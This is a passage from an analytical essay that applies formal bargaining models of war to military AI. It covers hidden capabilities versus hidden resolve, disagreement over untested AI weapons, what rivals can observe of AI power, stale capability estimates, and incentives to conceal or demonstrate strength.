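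He finds that A's inability to bind itself does not raise the risk of war under either kind of uncertainty. B expects A to ask for more later, so it demands compensation in advance. This changes the terms of the first deal, but not A's gain from a low offer or its loss if B fights.

The prospect of a second round raises the risk of war only when B's strength is hidden. Suppose each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If B is strong, fighting is decisive with probability 0.6, and B wins 40 per cent of decisive wars. If B is weak, fighting is decisive with probability 0.8, and B wins 20 per cent of decisive wars. By Debs's formulas, a low offer in a single round leaves A better off by 0.08 if B is weak and worse off by 0.6 if B is strong. A therefore risks war only if it thinks the chance that B is strong is below about 12 per cent. With two equally important rounds, the possible loss is still 0.6,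 but the possible gain rises to about 0.19, so A risks war if it thinks that chance is below about 24 per cent.

The saving is larger mainly because a decisive victory now wins the territory twice, so the difference in strength counts for more. The rest of the increase arises because a weak B is less likely to hold out until a stalemate and get a better offer, so it will settle for less. This second effect appears only when A is the stronger side. If B hides its cost instead, a resolute and an irresolute B differ only in a cost that each bears once, and a stalemate is equally likely for both, so A's gamble is no more attractive with two rounds than with one.

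Results on the ratchet effect differ across models. In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) find that wars can last a long time when military capability is hidden, even if the two sides can exchange offers frequently. Debs reads their results as showing that A's inability to commit itself makes these wars even longer, but does not lengthen wars in which only resolve is hidden. He points out that they study the extreme case in which almost no time passes between offers. In both models, hidden capability is nevertheless more dangerous than hidden resolve.

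A state may hide both its capabilities and its resolve. Debs extends his model to this case and finds an equilibrium in which the stronger side hopes that the weaker will collapse, while the weaker hopes that the stronger will tire. The stronger side stays optimistic after a refusal, because a weak but determined rival might also refuse. Debs sees this in the Pacific War, which Japan began against an economy more than four times the size of its own. Japanese officials did not expect to force an American surrender, but thought that early successes might turn American opinion against the war. This fits the model, though Debs acknowledges a rival explanation, that Japan fought because it feared long-term decline.

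### Which kind of secret is AI?

None of these models is about AI, so applying them to AI requires inference. Many AI secrets concern capability. A state might hide a model that plans operations better than its rival's staff can, a cyber tool that can shut down the rival's radar, or the share of its drone swarm that would still work under jamming. Each would change the rival's own chance of winning, so the rival could not work out what it stood to gain or lose from war.

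Replacing soldiers with machines affects resolve because it lowers the cost of war for a government that mainly fears losing soldiers. As Lindsay pointed out, a smaller disagreement can then rule out a settlement. In the middle row of the drone table, cutting each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.07 would lower the limit on the sum of the two estimates from 1.2 to 1.14. The estimates add up to 1.16, so no procedure could still guarantee peace. The change would make the existing uncertainty about strength more dangerous without increasing it.

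Unmanned forces might even reduce uncertainty about resolve. Suppose B's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.3, depending on how much its government minds losing soldiers. If machines halved those losses, the difference would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1, and A would gain less by gambling on the larger demand. But a war with a resolute B would also cost the two sides less, so the risk of war need not fall. The cost of a war also includes money, damage to cities and civilian deaths, which unmanned forces may do little to reduce.

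Automated response could affect both capabilities and resolve. A system that fires back without waiting for orders may improve a state's chance of winning by reacting faster. It may also make the state act as if it were resolute, since leaders who dreaded a war might be unable to stop the system in time. A rival that did not know how much the state had automated would be unsure of the state's strength and its willingness to fight. The system would deter an attack only if the rival knew about it.

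Hidden capability and hidden resolve also call for different signals. A public promise that would be embarrassing to break can show resolve, but not that a drone swarm works. A government can demonstrate that with a successful trial under jamming, though the trial wouldn't show that it would use the swarm. Slantchev notes in his theory of military threats that military moves are costly in themselves, change the balance of power and can reveal capability, so a deployment may show both resolve and capability. Sending machines would probably be a weaker sign of resolve than sending troops, because an irresolute government would be more willing to risk losing them.

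In Fey and Ramsay's framework, a weak state can do anything in a negotiation that a strong one can, so it can always pretend to be strong. Their theorem leaves out demonstrations that a weak state cannot fake, such as a trial that only a working system could pass. There is no comparable test of willingness to bear losses. Uncertainty about strength therefore makes a settlement harder to reach than uncertainty about resolve does, but it is in principle easier to remove, provided that the system's owner can safely let its rival watch.

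AI seems more likely to increase uncertainty about capabilities than about resolve. A rival can often see that machines have replaced soldiers, but it cannot easily tell how good their software is, and an update may change the software's quality. If so, AI adds mainly to the kind of uncertainty that is more dangerous in the models.

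## Formal models: when neither side knows how its own AI weapons will perform

In the models so far, somebody knows how strong each state is. D has seen the trials of its drones and S has not, so D has private information it can hide. A state with a new weapon may have no such information, because it doesn't know how the weapon will perform in a war either. *Self-uncertainty* is a side's ignorance of how well its own forces or weapons would perform.

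War can be less likely when neither state knows how well D's weapons will perform than when only D knows. In the version of the drone example where D's chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.7, war had probability 0.6 when only D knew which. If nobody has run the trials, both states put D's chance of winning at 0.54. With a cost of war of 0.1, D will accept 0.44 of the territory, and S would rather offer that than fight. D could bring back the risk of war by running the trials in secret, since S would no longer know which offer D would accept.

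This peace depends on both states arriving at the same 0.54. They have no evidence from combat, so it is not obvious that they would.

### Why two states with the same evidence might disagree

Game theorists' usual reason for expecting agreement is the view, often called the Harsanyi doctrine, that rational people's beliefs differ only because their information differs. It comes from articles of 1967 and 1968 in which the economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to analyse games whose players know different things. The analyst imagines that chance first assigns each player its characteristics, using odds known to everyone. Each player then learns its own characteristics and revises the odds by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Fearon's argument and Aumann's theorem both depend on these shared initial odds, called a common prior.

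*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam 2004) drops the assumption that both sides start from a common prior. It models war as a random walk, in which the advantage shifts back and forth until one side prevails. The two nations begin with different beliefs about who would eventually win, and this difference is one of the basic causes of war in the model. The difference reflects different ideas of how the world works, so two governments can see the same battle and draw different lessons from it. Smith and Stam thought this was closer to how real states behave.

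In a simple example, A has built an untested drone swarm, and A and B watch the same trials of it. Both take the swarm's success rate as A's chance of winning a war. A's general staff believes in swarms and starts as if it had already seen eight successes and two failures, a Beta(8,2) prior. B's staff believes in jamming and starts as if it had seen two successes and eight failures, a Beta(2,8) prior. Each side then adds the real results to its imaginary ones. After six successes in ten trials, A puts its chance of winning at 14/20, while B puts A's chance at 8/20.

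If war costs each side 0.1 and the swarm succeeds in 60 per cent of its trials, the estimates develop as follows:

| Trials seen by both | A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Sum of the two minimum demands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.40 | no deal |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | no deal |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.00 | borderline |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.15 left to bargain over |

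The gap between the estimates is 6/(10 + n) after n trials, however many of them succeed. No deal exists while the gap is larger than the combined costs of war, which is the case here with fewer than 20 trials. If each side's cost fell to 0.05, a deal would require at least 50 trials.

Neither state has a secret in this example. Each can know the other's estimate, and the reasons for it, and still think it wrong, so disclosure would not help, and no arbitrator could find a division that both preferred to war. Only more shared evidence helps, and a software update can make old evidence obsolete. Suppose that A installs a major update after the hundredth trial, and both sides decide that an old trial is now worth only a tenth of a new one. The hundred trials then count as ten, the estimates return to 0.70 and 0.40, and there is again no division that both prefer to war.

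### Fey and Ramsay's objection

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, replied that theorists don't need different priors to explain such disagreements. They describe six equally likely states of the world, and A would win a war against B in the first two. The true state is the second. A knows from its training, advisers and intelligence that the true state is either the second or the sixth, so it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B knows only that it is the second, fifth or sixth, and puts A's chance at 1/3. Both then watch a foreign war in which a new weapon is used, and learn that the sixth state is false. A becomes certain of victory, while B raises its estimate of A's chance only to 1/2. They disagree more than before, although they started from a common prior and learned the same fact.

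Fey and Ramsay's second objection is that different priors explain too little. Priors that come from education, culture or experience reflect information, so a common prior is the appropriate assumption. If priors come from something else, it is unclear what they represent. In their view, saying that states fight because their priors differ is close to saying that states fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006) denied that their departure from the common-prior convention was unnecessary.

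The two positions are closer than this exchange suggests. In their 2007 article on mutual optimism, Fey and Ramsay prove that any model with different priors and fully rational leaders can be rewritten as one with a common prior and leaders who make errors in processing information, and vice versa. Leaders behave the same way in both models because each action has the same expected gains and losses.

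One of their examples, adapted here to drones, shows the kind of error involved. A's drone swarm will either work, fail because of jamming or fail because of a software fault, with probabilities 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, and A wins only if it works. If it works, A's leaders know. If it has one of the two weaknesses, they consider both that weakness and success possible but forget the other weakness. They should infer that the swarm will fail, because they would have known if it worked, but they miss this and put their chance of winning at 3/5. B knows only the original odds and puts its own chance of winning at 4/7. If war costs each side 0.05, A demands at least 0.55 of the territory and B at least about 0.52, which together exceed the whole territory. Someone who saw only A's decisions could not tell whether its leaders had made this mistake or had reasoned correctly from a more hopeful prior.

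Fey and Ramsay prefer to speak of errors because an error is at least a mechanism that historians can look for. That seems like good advice for people who study past wars. But their six-state example works only because A and B have different private information, so it does not show that a common prior can explain disagreement over entirely public evidence. And even if a general staff's faith in swarms reflects decades of experience, the staff cannot share that experience in a form a rival would accept. On either account, releasing the test data might leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

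### How far trials can predict performance in war

In the swarm example, both states treated success in trials as equivalent to success in war. Real trials are a less reliable guide, because a wartime enemy can study the system and change tactics to defeat it. A narrow system, such as one that recognises a particular type of vehicle, may be fairly easy to measure on a test range, but its score there would not show how well it would do against an opponent who had learned to disguise those vehicles.

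*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) contrasts war with the controlled commercial settings where AI has succeeded. Lindsay argues that AI depends on plentiful data and on clear judgements about what to predict and how to use the prediction. Companies have both because stable institutions supply common standards, repeated transactions and agreed goals. Wars are rare and differ from one another, and the enemy tries to corrupt the data.

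He takes eight conditions that favour automation from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell and finds that war makes nearly all of them hard to meet. Automation works best, for example, when there are many past cases to learn from, clear feedback on success, and a task that changes slowly. Armed forces can generate data on test ranges, but opponents have reason to fight in places and ways the system wasn't trained for. Tolerance for error is the easiest condition to meet because commanders already accept that some bombs miss. They would accept much less error in nuclear operations.

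Lindsay's main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. The programmers would have had to build in assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could make wrong by changing those weapons on the day of battle. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Parnas recalled programmers flown by helicopter to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

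Lindsay's article is partly out of date, because it described all the AI then attracting attention as automated prediction, and general-purpose AI as science fiction, while models now carry out long tasks on their own. But realistic testing is difficult however capable the software is, and a more capable system may surprise its owner in more ways. The difficulty also varies by task. Lindsay expects AI to work best in logistics, administration and intelligence analysis, which resemble civilian work, so a state should know more about how its supply software will perform in a war than about how its autonomous weapons will. A state that has used such weapons in battle, as in Ukraine, should know more about them than one that has only tested them.

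If trials are a poor guide to combat, running more of them may not bring two states' estimates closer. In the swarm example, suppose that after many trials both sides agree on the success rate but disagree about whether it will carry over to war. If it does, A wins with probability 0.8, and if not, with probability 0.3. A thinks the probability that it will carry over is 0.9, so it estimates its chance of winning at 0.75. B thinks that probability is only 0.3, so it estimates A's chance at 0.45. If war costs each side 0.1, the gap of 0.3 between their estimates exceeds the combined cost of 0.2 and rules out a deal. More trials on the same test range would not narrow the gap.

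### Why a state might overrate its own weapons

Disagreement leads to war only if each state rates its own chances higher than its rival does. If A had doubted the swarms and B had believed in them, then after ten trials A would have put its own chance of winning at 0.40 and B its own at 0.30. Their demands would have summed to 0.50, leaving half the territory to bargain over. The danger therefore depends on whether states tend to be more hopeful about their own weapons than their rivals are.

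In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon thinks wars often begin when an aggressor believes it can win quickly and easily, frequently because it thinks it has mastered a new technology first. His examples include Germany's confidence in its railways and arms industry in 1914, American faith in helicopters and bombing in Vietnam, and the hope that precision weapons would make the 2003 invasion of Iraq easy. He fears that AI could encourage the same overconfidence by seeming to offer a way to knock out an enemy's leadership at once.

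His cases are suggestive, but he chose them from wars that happened. To show that new technology raises the risk of war, we would also need to know how often leaders had such a technology, felt confident and stayed at peace. The 1914 case is disputed, since Fey and Ramsay read Moltke's words as evidence of a commitment problem. Most of the examples also concern the attacker's confidence. A confident attacker can start a war against a defender that is not overconfident, but in the bargaining model that defender could usually have prevented the war by offering enough.

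Leaders also depend on others to tell them how good their forces are. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021) models the leader of state A, whose intelligence agency misleads him. A's strength is high, medium or low. The agency and state B both know which, but A's leader does not. The agency sends the leader a report, the leader makes B a single offer, and B accepts or fights. The agency values victory more than the leader does, so when A is strong or medium, it would rather fight than accept the peaceful deal A could get. It doesn't want to fight when A is weak, because A would be sure to lose.

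Suppose that A would win with probability 0.75 if its strength is high, 0.5 if it is medium and 0 if it is low, and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. An agency that values victory one and a half times as much as A's leader does will report low strength honestly, but will report high strength when the truth is medium. The leader knows this, so when the agency reports high strength, he can infer only that A's strength is medium or high. If those two levels are equally likely, he can demand 0.6 of the territory, which B will accept at either level, or 0.85, which B will accept only if A's strength is high. The larger demand gives him 0.85 half the time and a war worth 0.4 the other half, for an average of 0.625. This is more than 0.6, so he makes the larger demand, and war occurs whenever A's strength is medium. If the agency shared the leader's preferences, it could tell him the truth,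 and there would be an equilibrium in which war never occurs.

This is the risk-return trade-off again, except that the leader is gambling on his own strength. Davis himself says it is implausible that B would know A's strength better than A's leader does. He assumes it to show that ignorance of one's own side can be enough to cause war, and he labels the paper an extremely preliminary draft. His model also requires somebody in the state to know its true strength. It therefore fits a case where engineers know that a targeting system fails in bad weather and their superiors do not tell the leader, but not one where nobody has discovered the problem.

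The desire for money may distort reports about military AI more often than the desire for war does. Lindsay notes that armed services and contractors have political and economic reasons to oversell AI, and that most policymakers find such claims hard to check. A service that exaggerates to win funding may become more candid when war is near, because its own people would have to fight with the system. But by then the leader may have based his demands on years of favourable reports.

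### Whether shared ignorance makes states cautious

A government that doesn't know whether its AI weapons will work has good reason not to rely on them, so uncertainty should arguably make both sides less confident and war less likely.

In standard theory, two equally ignorant states with a common prior assign chances of winning that sum to one, so their ignorance does not change the bargaining range. Ordinary risk aversion does not change it either. For a state that cares only about winning or losing, a 60 per cent chance that its probability of winning is 0.7 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 0.3 are together equivalent to a known probability of 0.54.

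Not knowing the odds makes a government more cautious only if it dislikes unknown odds in themselves, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Suppose both governments believe only that A's chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7. If each plans for its own worst case, it puts its own chance at 0.3. With war costs of 0.1 for each side, each demands at least 0.2 of the territory, which leaves 0.6 to bargain over, compared with 0.2 if they had agreed on even odds. But if each plans for its best case, each demands at least 0.6 and no deal is possible. Leaders could plan either way with the same information, and which way they choose is a question for experiments on overconfidence.

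New evidence can also leave both sides pessimistic. In another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, both states initially give A a 1/3 chance of winning. After both learn the same fact, A still puts its chance at 1/3, but B raises its estimate of A's chance to 1/2. Each now rates its opponent's chances higher than the opponent does, so a deal is easier to reach than before.

Caution in some disputes does not cancel overconfidence in others. Suppose there are three disputes, and in each one war would cost each side a tenth of the value of what is in dispute. No deal then exists if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning sum to more than 1.2. At first the sums are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so all three disputes can be settled. Then a new and poorly understood weapon changes the sums to 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The average is still 1.0, but the third dispute now has no peaceful solution. The extra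 caution in the first doesn't offset this, because that dispute could already be settled. AI could therefore raise the risk of war without making states more confident on average, if it makes their combined estimates vary more from one dispute to another.

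## What a rival can and cannot see of AI-enabled military power

How much two states' estimates of military power can differ depends partly on how much each can see of the other's forces. Large hardware is hard to hide. In a 2026 report on space, the US Defense Intelligence Agency published a sharp photograph of a secret Chinese spaceplane in orbit. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ cảnh báo Trung Quốc mở rộng năng lực tác chiến*, a commercial satellite took it in 2024. Analysts also count ships and missiles. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* describes a study by a Washington consultancy that ranks China first in the world in both number of naval ships and stock of surface-to-surface missiles. For military AI, the same article gives only a 2020 study's estimate that China spent more than $1.6 billion a year, and even a current figure would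 not show what capabilities the money bought.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that AI has no visible indicator comparable to a missile count, because developers' progress lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Her essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

This contrast is easy to overstate. A count of tanks never showed how well their crews would fight, and Russia misjudged Japan's army in 1904. Some parts of AI-enabled power are also much easier to see than others.

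### Data centres, models and training data

Computing power is the most visible part of AI-enabled military power. Delaney argues that analysts can estimate a rival's data-centre capacity from satellite images and open sources, much as they estimate its stock of weapons. They cannot easily learn from outside which algorithms run in a data centre or what the resulting models can do. He expects this to become harder as developers keep their most advanced models private for longer.

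Even computing power is only partly visible, because chips are small and their owners can rent them out. A Reuters investigation found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports in *Κίνα* (2026). Nvidia has said that American export restrictions shut it out of China's data-centre market. Chinese companies can also rent American-designed chips in other countries, where a count of data centres on Chinese soil would miss them. Rules that the US Commerce Department announced in November 2026 require foreign data centres that serve companies from China and some other countries to identify the final users, according to SANA's *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية*. A picture of a data centre also does not show how much of its work is military.

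A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. They are stored as a computer file, so satellites cannot observe them, but anyone with a copy can run the model and test it. How much a rival knows about them therefore depends on whether it can get a copy.

A rival can often learn which AI models the Chinese military starts from. A November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives cites procurement records in which the Chinese military sought servers able to run the commercial models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) adds that the military has explored running these and other Chinese models on isolated internal networks. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so American analysts can download and test much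 the same software. They then know what the Chinese military started with, but not what it added through further training or by connecting the model to its own data and weapons. The committees also found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another leading developer, though what they discussed is unknown.

Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese researchers used American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. This would have given them direct experience of the commercial versions, but not of anything American forces had built on top of them.

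Outsiders can observe even less of training data and algorithms, but researchers write about the problems they face. According to SANA's account of the 2026 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Chinese researchers see a shortage of varied, realistic data as an obstacle to unmanned systems that must recognise what is around them. Data on how Russian drones perform in Ukraine could help fill that gap. American analysts can read about the shortage, but if Russia gave China the data, they might not find out.

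Delaney thinks, however, that a state that keeps a few spies in its rival's leading AI project will know a fair amount about the rival's capabilities and plans. Such spying may be feasible. The AI researcher Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Kreps, judges that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their technology.

In the drone example, a spy who told S whether D's drones worked could prevent the war without D disclosing anything. But S would have to trust the spy, and the spy would need access to the right information. Someone inside an AI company could report a model's test scores without knowing how an army used the model. Even the army may not know how well the model would work in combat.

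### Units, operators and updates

Exercises, displays and purchases reveal something about how armed forces use AI. According to SANA, the Commission's report says that Chinese exercises in 2026 included cooperation between crewed and uncrewed systems, AI that recognises targets and allocates fire among them, and software that supports commanders' decisions. China also showed a system for controlling drone swarms and a large aircraft that can launch smaller drones. A rival can learn from this which uses the Chinese military considers worth practising, but it is harder to learn how many ordinary units could do the same, or whether the target recognition would work against an enemy trying to defeat it.

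It can also be hard to tell which uses of AI are military. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another essay in the collection, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need intrusive access to a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. For example, ChinaTechNews lists both practice attacks on computer networks and the writing of medical records among the Chinese military's uses of AI, and a server bought for one could be used for the other.

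Two armed forces with the same model might get different results from it. Before testing a model, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, chooses the software that gives the model its tools and adjusts that software to remove spurious failures, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its results probably slightly understate what some models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A state that downloads a rival's model therefore learns what its own engineers can do with it, but the rival's engineers may be better or worse.

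A rival also has difficulty seeing how people habitually use an AI system's output. Some Chinese researchers worry that commanders would trust automated assessments too much in a crisis, according to *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times report. A rival might learn of such overreliance from a spy on the staff, but not from satellite images.

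Software updates can change what a weapon does without changing its appearance. Two drones with the same airframe may run different software, and either may get a new version overnight. A rival that captured one last year knows what it could do then, but that knowledge may be out of date. If the force relies on a closed model hosted on a developer's servers, the developer may change the model as well. Downloaded weights stay the same until the user changes them, so a rival with its own copy at least has a stable starting point.

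### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original data, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in METR's November update. At that rate, the time horizon doubles three times a year, so an estimate that was accurate a year ago is now too low by a factor of eight.

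The rate itself is uncertain. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it had cut this to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and newer models have since exceeded its projections. The table gives the factor by which an old estimate would be too low at each rate:

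| Doubling time | Estimate three months old | Estimate six months old | Estimate a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

A careful analyst would correct an estimate for its age, but the correction depends on the rate used. A year-old figure would be multiplied by 2.8 at AISI's November rate and by 5.9 at its February rate.

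A small example shows how old estimates could produce mutual optimism. Suppose that two states are equally strong, with 12 units of conventional strength and 8 of strength from AI, and that the AI part has grown eightfold in a year. Each knows its own current strength but thinks its rival still has the 1 unit of AI strength it had a year ago. If a state's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength, each puts its own chance at 20/33, or about 0.61, and the two estimates sum to 1.21. If war costs each side 0.1, a deal is possible only when the sum is at most 1.2, so they cannot settle. If each had assumed that its rival's AI strength had doubled every eight months, the sum would be 1.15, and they could settle. They could also settle without this correction if AI made up less of their strength. With 40 units of conventional strength each, the estimates would sum to 1.08.

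The example assumes that military strength from AI grows as fast as task length, but there is no good reason to believe this. METR's tasks are self-contained problems, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check. In May 2026, METR warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

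Multiplying task length by a given factor does not raise difficulty by a fixed amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

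Models also do worse where success is harder to check. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI does in practice. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal work, in which the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. Much of a military staff's work probably resembles these messier tasks more than METR's tasks.

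Test scores, even current ones, are hard to translate into military strength. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein notes that there is no obvious way to turn the share of test questions a system answers correctly into a chance of victory. He is discussing a hypothetical war between humans and AI systems, but the point applies equally to states, whose general staffs could agree on every published score and still disagree about *p*.

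### What becomes public, and what developers hold back

Several things make AI less secret than a typical weapons programme. A company that sells access to a model lets its customers find out what the model can do, and those customers may include foreign military researchers. Engineers who change jobs take methods with them, though presumably less often between rival countries than between neighbouring companies. Independent organisations also publish evaluations, but these are incomplete. METR, for example, warns that its list is not a full record of the most capable models, and it publishes an estimate only once a model is public.

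Open-weight models also limit how long an advantage can last. AISI tested two of them against earlier closed models, whose weights are private. The better one, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

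If the two sides' models are only a few months apart, a state can use its own as a rough guide to its rival's. At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means task lengths differ by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.8. That error is smaller than the error from relying on a year-old estimate. But AISI says its results support no conclusions about capabilities outside cyber, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also warns that future open models may not reproduce the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

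The lag AISI reports is also the time between release dates. A state that used a model for six months before its developer released anything comparable would have a longer lead than the published gap suggests, and developers do have such unreleased models. From August to October 2026, METR had access to internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

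In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger TheZvi argues that unreleased models rule out the claim that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that claim. The unreleased models had a fairly small effect on the estimate, however. Including them raised the speed-up Anthropic had earlier reported from 1.7 times to 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

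METR could not publish most of the evidence it considered most useful because Anthropic removed it, explaining that the confidential details might help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic was trying to keep information from competitors, but the effect on a foreign government is much like that of military secrecy, because the government would know that progress had accelerated but could not check the evidence. Even the full evidence would not have shown what an army could do with these models, because they are general-purpose.

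### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues that, because AI lacks visible indicators, the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, rather than the arrival itself. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. States that cannot tell what a rival has, or whether it is meant for attack or defence, assume the worst. They build up their own forces and may feel pressure to strike before they fall behind. Her historical parallel is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A longer period of uncertainty gives states more chances to miscalculate, so faster development could be safer, provided that rivals can observe it. AGI might then help governments foresee how a crisis would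 unfold.

This argument depends mostly on the proviso. Kreps assumes that governments can see indicators such as test results and the scale of training, and she admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open while its rival is secretive. Her proposed remedies include tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. These would mostly help outsiders see data centres, which they can already see best, and would reveal much less about what the models can do.

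Faster doubling of capabilities could also make matters worse, because each estimate would go out of date sooner. The period of ambiguity might then be shorter but more confusing. A sudden shift in power would aggravate the commitment problem even if both sides saw it coming. Brundage objects that fast competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. The collection's editors ask whether competition also makes openness less likely, and Anthropic's reason for removing METR's evidence suggests that it can.

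The Cold War parallel is also inconclusive. During the 1960s both superpowers acquired reconnaissance satellites and nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. Crises between them may have become rarer because of these developments rather than because a technological transition had ended.

### How American and Chinese assessors judge each other

Kreps claims that uncertain states assume the worst, and recent assessments fit that claim better than they fit a picture of two confident rivals. The US-China Commission considers Chinese chips inferior to the best American ones, but it concludes that China has made progress with military AI and is trying to get around export controls. The two House committees want Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure.

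The New York Times reviewed more than 100 studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers. Some of the researchers fear that American AI could help to find and destroy China's nuclear missiles, and that American leaders might come to see a first strike as feasible. US Strategic Command says it wants AI to improve its decision-making, but researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences argue that AI in nuclear decision-making could speed up American choices in a crisis and leave rivals less time to respond.

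Fearon, who also contributed to the collection, doubts that even AGI would make a first strike reliable. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys or move its forces unpredictably. If he is right, these Chinese researchers overrate American AI.

None of this shows what either government privately believes. The Chinese studies are by researchers and are not official statements, and American committees that want tighter restrictions have reason to stress the threat. But if leaders shared these views, each side would be overrating its rival, which is the opposite of mutual optimism. In the basic bargaining model, that makes a settlement easier to reach today. It would still not reassure a Chinese government that expected American AI to threaten its missiles in a few years.

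## Concealing, exaggerating and demonstrating AI capabilities

The owner of an AI-enabled force partly controls what a rival sees of it, and may have reason to either exaggerate or conceal its strength. In the drone example, D's chance of winning is 0.3 if the drones fail and 0.7 if they work, and war costs each side 0.1. D gets 0.2 of the territory if S knows that the drones fail, and 0.6 if S is convinced that they work. D would therefore like to look strong if the drones are faulty, but may prefer to look ordinary if they work, because S could prepare better jamming if it knew about the capability.

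Bluffing looks like the easier problem to solve. A weak state can claim to be strong, but a strong state may be able to prove it. If strong states can offer proof, a rival may treat any state that offers none as weak. Bluffing would then stop working, and the two sides could settle based on the true odds.

### Why states keep secrets they could prove

Such proof has often been available. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015, not the Lindsay who writes about AI) describes a case from the American Civil War. In September 1862, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had heard claims of overwhelming strength before, so he asked to see the army. A Confederate general rode along the lines with him, and Wilder counted the guns and surrendered without another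 battle.

Lindsey argues that states do not reveal their capabilities more often because a rival who learns about a capability can plan against it, so revealing strength may reduce it.

Suppose a state's hidden system gives it a 0.7 chance of winning, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting while the system is secret is worth 0.6 to the state. If the state reveals the system, its rival adapts and the state's chance of winning falls to p′. War would then be worth p′ − 0.1 to the state, and a settlement would save the two sides a total of 0.2. If they split this saving equally, the state gets p′. The state is better off revealing the system only if p′ is above 0.6.

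If p′ would fall to 0.5, the state is better off keeping the secret and fighting. A rival that knew about the system but had no time to counter it would give up as much as 0.8 of the territory to avoid the war. But the state can't explain why the rival should offer that much without revealing the system, which would help the rival prepare.

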